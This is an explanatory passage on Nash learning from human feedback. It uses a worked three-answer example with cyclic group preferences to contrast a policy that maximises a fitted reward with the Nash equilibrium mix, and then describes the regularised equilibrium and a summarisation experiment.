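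$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\text{ beats }\pi')$$

This defines a game in which two players each choose a policy, trying to give the answer that people prefer. The players are in a Nash equilibrium when both use π\*.

In one of their examples, three groups of people judge three answers. Each group has one firm preference and is evenly split on the other two pairs. If 30 per cent of people firmly prefer B to A, 35 per cent prefer A to C and 35 per cent prefer C to B, then across the whole population B beats A in 65 per cent of comparisons, while A beats C and C beats B in 67.5 per cent each.

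| Answer | Average share of comparisons won | Best policy for a fitted reward | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51.25% | 100% | 35% |
| B | 48.75% | 0% | 35% |
| C | 50% | 0% | 30% |

A reward function fitted to all the pairs scores A slightly higher, so a model that maximises it always gives A, although most comparisons between A and B favour B. If the group that prefers B to A grew from 30 to 37 per cent and the other groups shrank equally, the model would switch to always giving B, while the equilibrium would change only slightly. Munos and colleagues think the equilibrium's mix of answers represents a divided population better.

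In the equilibrium, every answer wins half its comparisons against the mix, so the model's frequencies don't rank the answers. Each answer's frequency rises with the margin between the other two. B beats A by the narrowest margin, so the model gives C least often. If more people came to prefer A to C, the model would give B more often, not A.

A utility function with an entropy term can fit the frequencies from any single menu, including this one. We can test that explanation by removing C. Under it, A and B have equal utilities, so the agent would split evenly between them. The Nash policy would always give B, because B beats A. Under that policy, putting C back would raise A's share from 0 to 35 per cent. This would violate regularity, so changing tastes couldn't explain it either.

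In practice, Munos and colleagues add a penalty for departing from a reference model μ, with weight τ. There is then exactly one equilibrium, and it satisfies

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\mu(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y\text{ beats }\pi^*)}{\tau}\right)$$

They tested the approach on text summarisation, with a large language model as the judge. In 60 per cent of comparisons, the judge preferred the summaries of one of their models to those of a model trained on a fitted reward. They caution that the two approaches relied on separately trained programs, so the experiment doesn't show which is better. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) has since developed a more stable training method for the same kind of equilibrium and applied it to language models.

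If an observer applied Rafailov and colleagues' formula to such a model, the reward it gave each answer would measure how often that answer beats the model's own mix of answers. These rewards would look sensible, but they would change whenever the mix did. In the three-answer example with a very small τ, A wins about half its comparisons against the mix. If the developers removed C and trained the model again, nearly all its answers would be B, and A would win only about 35 per cent of its comparisons, although nobody's opinion of A had changed.
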